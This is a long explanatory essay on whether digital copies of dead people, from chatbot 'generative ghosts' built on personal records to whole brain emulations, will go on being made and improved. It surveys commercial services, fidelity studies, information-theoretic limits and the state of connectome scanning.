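# Will digital copies of humans go on being made and improved long after the originals have died?

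## What counts as a digital copy of a person, and what would it mean to go on improving one?

A digital copy of a person is software meant to reproduce how a particular person talks, what they remember, how they make decisions and, in the most ambitious version, how their brain works. Relatives and companies already make crude copies, in the form of chatbots built from a dead person's messages and recordings. Nobody has yet made a copy that runs a faithful model of a human brain's cells and connections, though some researchers expect one within decades. Software does not age, and anyone with the file and a suitable machine can duplicate it, so a copy could outlast the original person by centuries. It is harder to say whether anyone will go on making and improving such copies for that long, which depends on money and law as much as on engineering.

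Suppose a schoolteacher dies in 2030, aged eighty, leaving forty years of email, a diary and some long recorded interviews. Her children pay a company to turn these into a program that talks the way she did. By 2230, everyone who met her is dead. The program may sit unopened in an archive. Her distant descendants may consult it at weddings. Or a firm may run ten thousand versions of it as tutors, all so heavily altered that little of her is left in any of them. One could say that the copy is "still around" in each case, but each requires different things to have gone right over those two hundred years.

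### Records or brain

The teacher's program is a behavioural replica, a digital copy built from a person's records, usually with a language model (an AI trained on a vast body of text to continue any passage plausibly). Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, use the term "generative ghost" for an AI copy of a dead person that can produce new material in character, and they distinguish it from programs that only play back what the person left. Fredbot, for example, a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in memory of his father, answered questions with exact quotations from his father's papers. A generative ghost should be able to comment on an election held after the person died, but to do so it has to go beyond the records, and whatever it adds is a guess about what the person would have said.

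A brain emulation (or upload, or em) starts from the brain instead. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the standard description, which is to scan a particular brain in detail and then build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The makers would need a good model of the brain's small parts and a record of how those parts connect in that particular brain, but they would not need to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared the job to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a viable emulation must include the neurons' wiring and activity, the way activity changes the wiring, and certain other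 cells and hormones.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference between imitating a brain and emulating it in a few symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, *simulates* the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than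 the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) considers a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Better language models will make better guesses from the teacher's email, but they cannot recover from it anything she left out.

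A copy's fidelity is how closely it matches the original in behaviour, memory and, for an emulation, inner workings. Fidelity is separate from the kind of copy. Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum features a model needs to count as an emulation, including a complete and verified wiring diagram and connections that can grow and die back. They add that a model could have all of these and still be inaccurate. In an hour's talk, a bad emulation might resemble the teacher less than a good replica would.

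Sandberg and Bostrom rank success in levels. The lowest are a parts list and a stored scan. Above them is a model that shows brain-like activity such as sleep, then one that behaves like a human being in general, then one that is more like this particular brain than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. They leave the top three achievements unexamined because nobody knows how to test for them properly: filling the person's social role so well that acquaintances cannot tell the difference, having the same kind of conscious experience, and being the same person. A behavioural replica aims only for the social role and skips the levels below it. This makes it much cheaper to make, but it also means that a convincing conversation with one is weak evidence that it has achieved anything else on the list.

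### Stored, running, copied, improved

Four different facts can hide behind the claim that a copy still exists.

Someone may simply keep the file, which does nothing while it is stored. For a replica, the file might be the program or the letters and recordings behind it; for an emulation, it might be the raw scan or a snapshot, a saved state of a copy from which new copies can start. Snapshots could be plentiful. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own time.

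Someone may run the copy, which takes hardware and electricity for as long as it runs. *Digital People FAQ*, a companion to a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, says that a digital person continues only while the owner of the server chooses to run it. The FAQ describes a fairly kind future in which the law requires a prepaid contract lasting at least a hundred years from the original's date of birth. The teacher was born in 1950, so her guaranteed time would end in 2050, with a hundred and eighty years still to go.

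Someone may make new copies, which Hanson's 1994 essay distinguishes from backing up. A backup replaces a lost copy, so there is still only one, whereas copying a running mind leaves two, which start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. All the copies that descend from one original, with whatever changes they pick up, form a lineage. Making new copies of the teacher is also separate from copying people who die in 2230, and either could stop while the other continues.

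Someone may also improve the copy, which is the most demanding of the four. A lineage can run for centuries without being improved. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes workers who each work briefly before a fresh copy of the same snapshot replaces them, so that their values never drift.

The four differ in how final a failure is. Morris and Brubaker use the phrase "second death" for the loss that mourners suffer when a ghost ceases to exist, and they list ordinary causes: the company fails, the family can no longer pay, a government bans the service, the software stops working on new machines, or a hacker disables it. Most of these stop a copy from running without necessarily destroying the file. A later generation could restart the copy if it still had the file and a machine that could read it, so only the loss of the last usable file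 is irreversible.

### What improvement could mean

Engineers might go back to the same data with better tools to make a closer copy of the teacher as she was. A company in 2060 could feed her email and interviews to a newer language model and get a replica that reproduces the humour the first one missed. With an emulation, engineers could reprocess the old scan using better models of how cells work. They could also add new evidence about her, such as a box of letters found in an attic.

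A copy might also learn from new experience. Morris and Brubaker distinguish static ghosts from evolving ones, giving the example of a bereaved parent's replica of a dead child, which could stay a child forever or could "age". *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), a study of how people engage with generative ghosts, still lists this choice among the basic dimensions of ghost design. Emulations could save a great deal of training, because one copy could learn a job and then be duplicated thousands of times with its skills intact. But there may be a limit to how long an emulation can keep learning. In 1994 Hanson thought that uploads might lose the ability to learn, or go mad in some unknown way, after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. In his 2016 book, they grow inflexible and retire within a few centuries. These are years as the emulation experiences them, and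 one running at a thousand times human speed would get through two hundred in about seventy-three days. Its owners could go back to a younger snapshot, but they would lose everything it had learned since.

Copies can also be edited directly. Builders can already do this easily with a replica by writing a rule, for instance that it must not tell the widow about an affair. Editing an emulation would be more like medicine. Shulman imagines software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or altered genes, and he expects most to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive.

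Selection requires only a test and a willingness to discard the minds that fail it, so experimenters don't need to know in advance which change will work. In Shulman's version, they make thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, teach them by different methods, test the results, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The variants can come from learning or from editing.

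A copy can be improved by making it more like its original, or by making it more useful, healthier, cleverer or nicer to talk to. These aims can conflict. For example, making a copy of a teacher more patient than the teacher ever was might improve it as a tutor but would make it less accurate. Rebuilding mostly serves the first aim, while the other three methods will usually serve the second unless somebody deliberately holds them to the first. By 2230 nobody could check the likeness from memory, so it would have to be checked against surviving records.

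### Thirty years of the idea

In a 1994 essay, Hanson supposed that people would learn to run brains as software before they could write human-level AI, and argued that cheap copying would then cause a population explosion and drive down wages. Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competing uploads might hand over their mental functions to specialised modules, one after another, until human-like minds had no niche left. He thought that preventing this could require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out what scanning, interpreting and running a brain would require, but did not cover these social consequences. In 2010 Shulman argued that groups of copies willing to be deleted for a shared aim would outcompete copies that wanted to live. Hanson's 2016 book described a whole society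 of emulations, including its wages, law and love affairs. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky added that whoever sets up a community of digital people could lock in its rulers or values for a very long time.

This line of work is nearly all about emulation and what would follow if it became cheap. The study of replicas developed largely separately, from research on mourning, online memorials and what happens to people's data after they die. Neither field focuses on what would happen to one dead person's copy over several centuries.

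### The conditions, and why multiplying them misleads

For people or their successors to be still making and improving copies of the long dead, five things have to hold.

1. **Good enough copies are possible.** What is good enough depends on the use: a family may settle for a familiar voice, an employer will want the skills.
2. **The data survive.** This covers the records, scans or snapshots, and the means of reading them.
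3. **Someone wants the copies and can pay for them.** The buyers might be descendants, firms, governments, or the copies themselves.
4. **Improvement does not ruin them.** Changes have to add up over many rounds without wrecking the mind they are meant to help.
5. **The result is still human-derived in a sense that matters.** A human-derived mind is one whose structure descends from a human brain or a human's records, however much it has changed. Read literally, that lets in almost anything at the end of a long enough lineage, so the hard part is saying how much has to remain.

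Keeping a file needs only the second of these. Improving a lineage for centuries needs all five.

The probability that all five conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Multiplying their separate probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. In that case, five conditions at 60 percent each give about 8 percent. But if the first has a 60 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance given those before it, the result is about 39 percent.

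Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and forecasting, named this error in *The multiple stage fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 74 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low estimate at the outset may have been reasonable. Silver's mistake was to leave his odds for the last two stages unchanged when four surprising things had already happened. A related mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is another route. For example, replicas could still persist even if nobody ever emulates a human brain.

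Dependence can also lower an estimate. In the example above, cutting one of the later figures from 90 percent to 30 lowers the answer from 39 percent to 13. The most obvious figure to cut is the one for demand. *Digital People FAQ* says digital people could be possible within the next few decades, mainly because advanced AI could speed up the science. But that AI may also do the copies' jobs for less, which would reduce demand for them. Hanson's 2016 forecast of heavy demand for emulated workers assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when the emulations arrive, and that assumption looks much weaker in 2026 than it did then.

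## Are copies of dead people already being made, and how close are they to the originals?

People have been making replicas of dead relatives for about a decade. The journalist James Vlahos recorded dozens of hours of conversation with his father, who died in February 2017, and used the transcripts to build a "Dadbot" that answered messages on Facebook. The transcripts ran to 91,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Say hello to Dadbot*. The researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad began a bot of his own late father around the same time. He did it less for his own grief than for children who would never know their grandfather, according to University of Washington Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* (2025).

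Companies now sell digital copies of dead people by monthly subscription. Re;memory charges $24 a month for three custom avatars, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Another service, Séance AI, charges $19.99 for animated pictures that smile, move their heads and speak in the dead person's voice.

It is harder to say how close these copies are to the originals, because the people best placed to check are dead. Mourners can judge the likeness, but they have reasons to overrate it. The most reliable measurements come from copies of living people, who can answer the same questions as their copies.

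### How a replica is made

Someone building a copy starts by gathering records of the person. If the original is still alive, they can sit for interviews. HereAfter and Almaya, two of the services that Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tried on themselves in *Synthetic afterlives*, ask users to record stories about their childhood, work or family for relatives to consult later. After a death, the family has to use whatever exists, such as messages, emails, voicemails, photographs and their own descriptions. These records are often lopsided, since someone may have written thousands of emails about invoices but said everything important to their children in person.

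The builder then has to get a language model to use the records. The easiest method is prompting, which means adding a description of the person and samples of their writing to the model's input before the conversation starts, along with an instruction to answer as that person. Jed Brubaker, who co-wrote *Generative Ghosts*, told CBS News that one prompt on a free ChatGPT account gives a "reasonable, although thin" representation. Fine-tuning takes more work. The builder continues the model's training on the person's own words, so that it writes like them by default.

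A large archive may not fit in a prompt, so builders often add a memory, which is a searchable store of the person's records. For each question, the software fetches the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt. The store can also hold notes on past conversations, so that the replica can refer to what a user said earlier. HereAfter and Almaya fetch material without passing it to a model and, like Fredbot, only play back what the person left.

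One program learns the pitch, accent and timing of a person's voice from recordings, and another animates a photograph of their face. The voice or the face can be wrong even when the words are right. When Kidd and Nieto McAvoy cloned one of their own voices, the one it was meant to sound like called it "too posh".

The owner of a Chicago marketing firm went through all of these steps, at unusual expense, to copy his father Richard, a former adman and entertainment producer. According to Reporter.gr, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, he gave Anthropic's chatbot Claude all 17,500 pages of the working papers he had inherited from his father, including client notes and an unfinished book. He took the voice from saved voicemails. For the face, his team used a 3D-printed model of his father's head, a television screen and a tilted mirror to produce a deliberately abstract image, something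 like a hologram. The copy, called RichieBot, took nineteen people six months and cost $150,000, partly because the firm wanted to show prospective clients what it could do.

The team also checked the result, which few builders do. A psychologist used three instruments to compare the bot with a profile of Richard from eleven people who had known him well. One was a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The bot came across as more extraverted than Richard, and it lacked his sense of humour. His son said it didn't have his laugh. The comparison relied on other people's memories of Richard, so it would have missed any error that all eleven shared.

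### Frozen at death, or still changing

A builder must also choose between freezing the replica at the date of death and letting it update from the news, its own conversations, or both. You, Only Virtual, an American company, builds the updating kind from messages, social media posts and voice recordings. Muldoon reports in *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?* that the company's chief executive, Justin Harrison, argues that a version of a dead person would not be authentic if it couldn't keep up with the times and respond to new information. He has a point, because a living mother would have heard about her son's divorce and had opinions about it, and a replica that has to be told again at every visit is clearly unlike her.

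Muldoon doubts that current technology can estimate how a personality would have developed. This seems right, but it applies to only part of updating a replica. Adding new facts is easy, so the replica can read about the divorce and respond in the manner of the woman who died. It is harder to work out whether ten more years would have softened her view of divorce. People change through illnesses, jobs and friendships, but the replica mostly has conversations with its users, so it is likely to drift towards whatever they repeat or reward.

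Some users may want a copy that differs from the original. Roro, a Chinese content creator whom Muldoon interviewed, had a difficult relationship with her mother, who died of cancer. She wrote out the main events of her mother's life for the chatbot platform Xingye, defined her patterns of behaviour, and adjusted the answers until she was satisfied. She also altered parts of their history, which made the chatbot gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. She found this healing, though each change made the chatbot a less accurate copy.

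The obvious way to test Harrison's view is to copy some living people, let half of the copies update for ten years, and see which half better predicts what the people then say. No one could have finished such a test yet, because language models good enough for it are only a few years old. The test also can't be run on people who have already died.

### What mourners and originals notice

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had sixteen bereaved people, aged 22 to 50, talk to generative ghosts. Each participant first filled in a short survey about someone they had lost, covering their relationship and the person's character and way of talking. A member of the team fed this to GPT-4 and passed its replies on through a text chat, editing them lightly. Participants spent about twenty minutes with each of two versions, in random order.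 One spoke in the first person, as the dead relative, and the other described the relative in the third person, like a family archivist.

The researchers had expected the difference between the first-person and third-person versions to matter more than it did. Participants generally found the first-person version more vivid and believable, and HealthDay (2026) reported that they strongly preferred it and that all of them would try a ghost again. The reactions described in the paper are more mixed. One woman called the first-person version "almost too real" and preferred the other. Several people started addressing the third-person narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. Another participant found the third-person version closer to her grandmother, who used to talk at people and rarely let them reply.

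Participants judged the bots mainly by how they spoke. One man's conversation was ruined by a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used, although the bot had his stepfather's background right. Another participant's grandmother would have said "mija" but none of the other Spanish endearments that the bot used. One participant's bot asked whether she was looking after her own heart as well as everyone else's. That question would suit almost anyone, but it struck her as so personal that she wondered where it had come from.

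This is weak evidence of fidelity, which the researchers were not trying to measure. The model had only a brief description of the person. Participants often asked about things they had never known, so they could not have caught a wrong answer, and they overlooked small mistakes when they were getting what they had come for. Each participant had only one session, and a human operator filtered the replies. But the study does suggest that a grieving person can find a replica worth talking to even when it is based on little data.

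People judge copies of themselves more strictly than others do. Jenny Kidd of Cardiff University and Eva Nieto McAvoy of King's College London copied themselves on four services for the Synthetic Pasts project, spending about two days on each. They recorded twenty memories for HereAfter and twenty for Almaya, uploaded WhatsApp messages and emails to Séance AI, and gave You, Only Virtual the same texts plus some long voice notes.

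HereAfter and Almaya gave back what the researchers had put in, which they found faithful but flat. The two generative services were livelier but less accurate. You, Only Virtual asked for a self-description, and the replica then kept telling its maker how funny, kind and driven she was. It also switched between the first and third person. Séance AI wrote stiffly when given emails and in short, emoji-filled bursts when given WhatsApp messages, but it couldn't move between the two styles as the person who wrote them does every day. It kept up a cheerful tone, emojis included, in a conversation about a death by drowning. The services sometimes made up memories. In an interview that Newsbomb's *Ερευνήτρια δημιούργησε ψηφιακό αντίγραφο του εαυτού της με AI* relays, Kidd later said that the copies contradicted themselves and offered a kind of generic, average version of a person. She added that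 many of these services collapse within a few years.

Only two people ran these tests, and both had reservations about the services from the start. They did so in autumn 2024, on models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably keep a consistent voice and change its tone when the subject was drowning, but it would still lack the real memories.

### Measuring copies of living people

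Social scientists have made the most careful measurements of how closely copies match their originals. They want to use copies of living people in place of survey respondents, so they need to know how often the copies answer as the originals would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, producing transcripts averaging 6,491 words. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour, along with a Big Five personality test and five economic games played for real money. A language model used each person's transcript to predict their responses. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview, because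 people's answers can change between sittings.

The researchers used this retest to normalise the scores. If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers, and their copy matches 68 percent of their answers, the copy's normalised accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 85 percent. The first version of the study reported 85 percent on the General Social Survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this does not mean the copies gave the right answer 85 percent of the time.

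A late-2026 revision uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5 and puts the raw scores first. They cover the 150 questions left after the researchers removed 27 that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words. The last column below shows each score divided by the retest figure.

| Where the answer comes from | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
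| Copy given only basic demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75 percent on the normalised scale. A better measure of individual likeness is how much the extra data narrows the 19.1-point gap between the demographic copy and the person's own retest. The interview closes 9.0 points of the gap, or 47 percent. Adding survey answers raises the figure to 65 percent.

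Personality showed a similar pattern. The correlation between the copies' trait scores and the people's own rose from 0.73 with demographics alone to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 for the retest. In the economic games, the extra data did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies with the most information missed people's actual choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for copies given only demographics and 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice in each game. The copies played too much like textbook rational agents. What people had said about themselves thus predicted their survey answers fairly well but did not help predict their choices when money was at stake.

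*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much less favourable results. Its "digital twins" were language models, each given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions. An earlier test of the same twins had reported a normalised accuracy of 88 percent, but had not compared this with the accuracy of predictions from demographics alone. Peng's team brought back 1,784 of the people for nineteen new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitudes to hiring by algorithm and their willingness to share misinformation. The team scored accuracy as one minus the average error, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when its original answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

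The twins averaged 0.748 and copies with only demographic information averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers helped more with a different measure, the correlation across people, which shows whether the twin of a trusting person is more trusting than the twin of a suspicious one. The correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for the demographic copies. So the twins could rank people a little, but they were poor at predicting any one person's actual answers.

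The twins also did badly as a group. On 105 of the 164 outcomes, their average differed significantly from the people's average. The typical gap was about as large as the error from asking ten people instead of the whole sample. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 outcomes, and were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they were copying. This looks like a statistical version of Kidd's complaint about the average person.

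Why do the two studies disagree? Park and colleagues had a newer model for their revision, and with interviews and surveys combined, their copies agreed with their own originals 73 percent of the time and with a generic copy 64 percent, which reverses Peng and colleagues' finding. But the model cannot be the whole explanation. Even GPT-4o, the model in the 2024 version, gained roughly eight points from the interviews. Peng's team, for their part, tried several newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and did no better than with GPT-4.1. The questions probably matter more. Park's interviewer asked about work, politics, religion and health, which is also what the General Social Survey asks about, whereas Peng's participants faced tasks that had little to do with their earlier answers. (Several of Park's co-authors later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though they collected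 the data before that.)

If this is right, a copy will become less accurate over time, because each decade after the original's death brings more questions that are remote from anything in the records. A copy of someone who died in 2030 might accurately predict their opinions on the politics of 2030 but do little better than a demographic stereotype at predicting what they would have thought about the politics of 2130, and nobody could tell from the way it talked.

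A system can predict how groups will answer without copying any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that had no interviews and no training records of individuals, yet got the direction of differences between groups right 84 percent of the time. On opinion surveys, only about 6 percent of its simulated answers would have had to change for the overall distribution to match the real one. Copies that are accurate about individuals can still be wrong about groups. Park's best-informed copies overstated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

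These tests also don't measure whether a copy seems like the person to their family, which is what the family would care about most. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview study compared recorded answers, and did not ask people who knew the participants well to judge the copies or check whether the likeness held up over time. A copy could get 73 percent of someone's survey answers right and still fail to capture their sense of humor.

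### What better AI can add after death

After a person dies, their friends can still fill in questionnaires, as Richard's did. Once those friends have died too, making the copy more like the original depends almost entirely on rebuilding it from the same archive with better tools.

Information theory sets a limit on how far this can go. Let X be the person, R the surviving records, K everything the builders know about people and the world in general, and C the copy. The builders make C out of R and K and nothing else, so

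I(X; C) ≤ I(X; R, K)

Here I(X; C) is the mutual information between person and copy, meaning how much the copy reduces one's uncertainty about the person. By the data-processing inequality, the copy can't carry more information about the person than the records and general knowledge together contain, no matter how they are processed. It can carry much less, and today's copies presumably do.

Better AI can therefore help in two ways. It can get more out of R, by reading bad handwriting, cleaning up a tape, or detecting that a woman changed the subject whenever her sister came up, and it can supply a larger K. Park and colleagues tested something close to the second when they fine-tuned a model on *other* participants' records and survey answers. Its accuracy on people it had not trained on rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, although it had no new information about them. The same method with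 demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so a better understanding of people in general seems to help mainly when there is a good archive to apply it to.

The researchers also tested how much accuracy improved when newer models used the same interviews from fifty participants and the same prompt. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 5.0 points, to 70 percent, compared with 80 percent for the participants' own retest. In the main study, adding people's survey answers to their interviews raised accuracy by 3.4 points with no change of model. The surveys and experiments had taken the typical participant 55 minutes. Two generations of AI progress therefore raised accuracy only somewhat more than about an hour of the person's time did, and that time can't be collected after the person has died.

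The transcripts help to explain this. The researchers had a model search each person's interview for their survey answers. It found 10.5 percent stated outright and 41.4 percent stated or implied, but only about a quarter stated or implied for political, social and moral attitudes. The copies still beat the demographic ones by about 5 points on questions where the interview gave no clear basis for an answer, so the models were also picking up something subtler. More of the same material would not have helped much, since removing a random 80 percent of the transcript lowered the copies' scores by only 2.3 points. A second archive of working papers would probably improve RichieBot less than an evening of candid conversation with Richard would have.

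The size of that archive gives a rough idea of how much is missing. At 2,000 characters a page, 17,500 pages come to 35 million characters. Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, since a good reader can predict most of each word from what came before. That makes 35 million bits, or a little over 4 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. Estimates of the storage needed for an emulation's state run to petabytes, and one petabyte is about 230 million times the size of Richard's papers.

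It would be too pessimistic to conclude from this ratio that nearly all of Richard is gone. Much of what a brain stores is shared with other people. Richard knew English grammar, how to read a face and what a contract is, and a language model can supply much of that without his files. Other things can be inferred, since a few demographic facts were enough to predict 60 percent of people's survey answers correctly. And much of the brain's physical detail probably doesn't affect what its owner says or does.

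The 4-megabyte figure also overstates how much the archive records about Richard, because notes about clients mostly contain information about the clients. General knowledge fills in the ways Richard resembled other Chicago admen, so the missing information is mostly about what set him apart from them, which is probably what his family would miss most.

Where the records leave something open, even an excellent model has to guess. Suppose the schoolteacher's brother borrowed money from her and never paid it back, and she could have left exactly the same records whether or not she would have forgiven him. A model in 2026 might give even odds that she would have. A model in 2230, built on far better knowledge of siblings and debts, might give a 70% chance. That is a real improvement, but a prediction of forgiveness would still be wrong for three in ten women with the same records.

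Her great-grandniece asks the copy about it anyway. If the copy always gives the answer that her records make most likely, then over thousands of questions it becomes more typical than the teacher ever was. If it picks answers at random, weighted by their probability, it keeps some of her unpredictability but may forgive the brother one day and curse him the next. Its builders can prevent that by having it store its first answer, but later builders may mistake that guess for a fact about her life. The copy could also say that it doesn't know. RichieBot did this at its public showing, and people still queued to ask it questions.

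Leaving better records before dying would help more, and that is becoming easier. Brubaker told the reporters on the RichieBot story that within five years most people will have AI agents that help with daily tasks and gather a lot of personal data, and that when the user dies, such an agent can become their ghost. Its records would include what people did as well as what they said about themselves, which might help with the kinds of choices that Park's copies got wrong. Someone who dies in 2050 after using such an agent for twenty years could leave a copy that is closer to them on its first day than RichieBot is ever likely to be to its original.

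## Could a dead person's brain be emulated, and by when?

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, or even the roughly 300 neurons of a worm. Forecasts of the first human emulation range from about a year after AGI (AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do) arrives to well into the twenty-second century.

An emulation requires the brain itself. If the schoolteacher's family bury or cremate her in 2030 without preserving her brain, no foreseeable invention could emulate her, and her descendants could have only a replica.

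### Reading the wiring

Emulating a brain involves two tasks, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, calls scanning and functionalization. Scanning records which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through what kind of junction, and how strongly. Functionalization means finding the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time.

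A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The memo allows 100 bits per synapse to record its partners, type, position and strength:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits

That is about 2 petabytes. Settings for the neurons themselves add less than 1 percent.

Extracting this information is slow, because technicians need to see details about 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. They treat the dead brain with chemicals that fix everything in place, cut it into slices 30 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one slice to the next. By the memo's estimate, a human brain would take 190,000 years of microscope time on current machines and cost roughly $100 billion. A team with 20,000 microscopes would need nearly ten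 years.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the brain tissue itself. Technicians embed pieces of the brain in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width, which spreads the tissue out until light microscopes can resolve the synapses. With the optics researchers have used so far, imaging a human brain this way would take even longer than with electron microscopes. Faster optics exist, and if engineers could adapt them, imaging might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. The method also lets technicians stain particular proteins, such as the receptors that help determine how a synapse responds. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but not which receptors it contains.

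Both methods destroy the brain, and no non-destructive method comes close to the resolution needed. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain resolves details of about 100 micrometres, which is thousands of times too coarse. Some light microscopes can resolve details of one micrometre in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. The memo's author doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find a fundamentally better method. Technicians therefore get one attempt per person, and can't go back if they later learn that they should have stained for another protein.

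Checking the software's tracing used to look hopeless. In the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution, a cubic millimetre of cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, writes for Asimov Press that Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts human checking about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours, but AI is likely to take over this kind of work completely.

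### Why the rules of learning are harder

A scan shows the brain at a single moment. To emulate the brain, the builders also need to know how it changes over time, and changes over longer periods are harder to work out.

Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for the brain, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), treats its state as one thing. Suppose that we split the state into a fast part v, the electrical activity passing through the neurons, and a slow part w, the connections and their strengths:

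v(t+1) = f(I(t), v(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + h(v(t), w(t), m(t))

Here m stands for the brain's chemistry, including hormones, drugs and which genes are active. For decades, biologists have understood much of f, which describes how neurons pass on signals within milliseconds. The rule h describes how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how connections grow and disappear over days and weeks. Most brain models so far leave h out, so w never changes.

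A frozen copy of the schoolteacher might recognise a photograph of her children, because most neuroscientists think long-term memories are stored mainly in w. But nothing that happened to the copy would leave a lasting trace, so it would be like a patient with severe amnesia who remembers her wedding but not the nurse who came in ten minutes ago. The memo suggests that a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

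To see directly how a synapse changes, an experimenter would want to image it in fine detail twice, days apart, but the first imaging destroys it. Researchers can follow changes in cells in a dish, but they don't know whether the same rules hold in a living brain. Long-term learning also depends on sleep, stress and the making of new proteins, which the usual models leave out. Small errors in modelling these changes could alter the copy's personality.

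The memo proposes growing human neurons in the laboratory, stimulating each in a known way, killing it after a set time and reading out its molecules. Each neuron would supply one example of how a cell of a given type, in a given state, responds to given inputs. A million examples might cost $100 million and a hundred million examples $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many would be needed. The expense would be largely one-off, because people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their rules of learning, so the rules that one team found could be used for everyone's brain.

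Some definitions of emulation don't require the ability to learn. The minimum features listed in the original *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* rule out a frozen model, but the minimum standard in the summary on its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), doesn't mention learning. Under that standard, somebody could announce the first human emulation long before there was a copy that could form new memories.

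### Worms and flies

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, the most advanced model of the worm, BAAIWorm, moves much as a real one does but can't learn. Modellers also need recordings of neural activity, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons while it is held still, but less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow.

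Recordings and wiring from the same animal would be better still. A team from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, and then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The project has taken more than five years and cost over $10 million.

Fruit flies have about 140,000 neurons, and by 2024 biologists had mapped all the connections in one fly's brain. A group at Berkeley turned the map into a working model. When they fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the activity that spread through the wiring roughly matched recordings from real flies. The model reproduced one act of feeding and one of grooming, and the group silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere.

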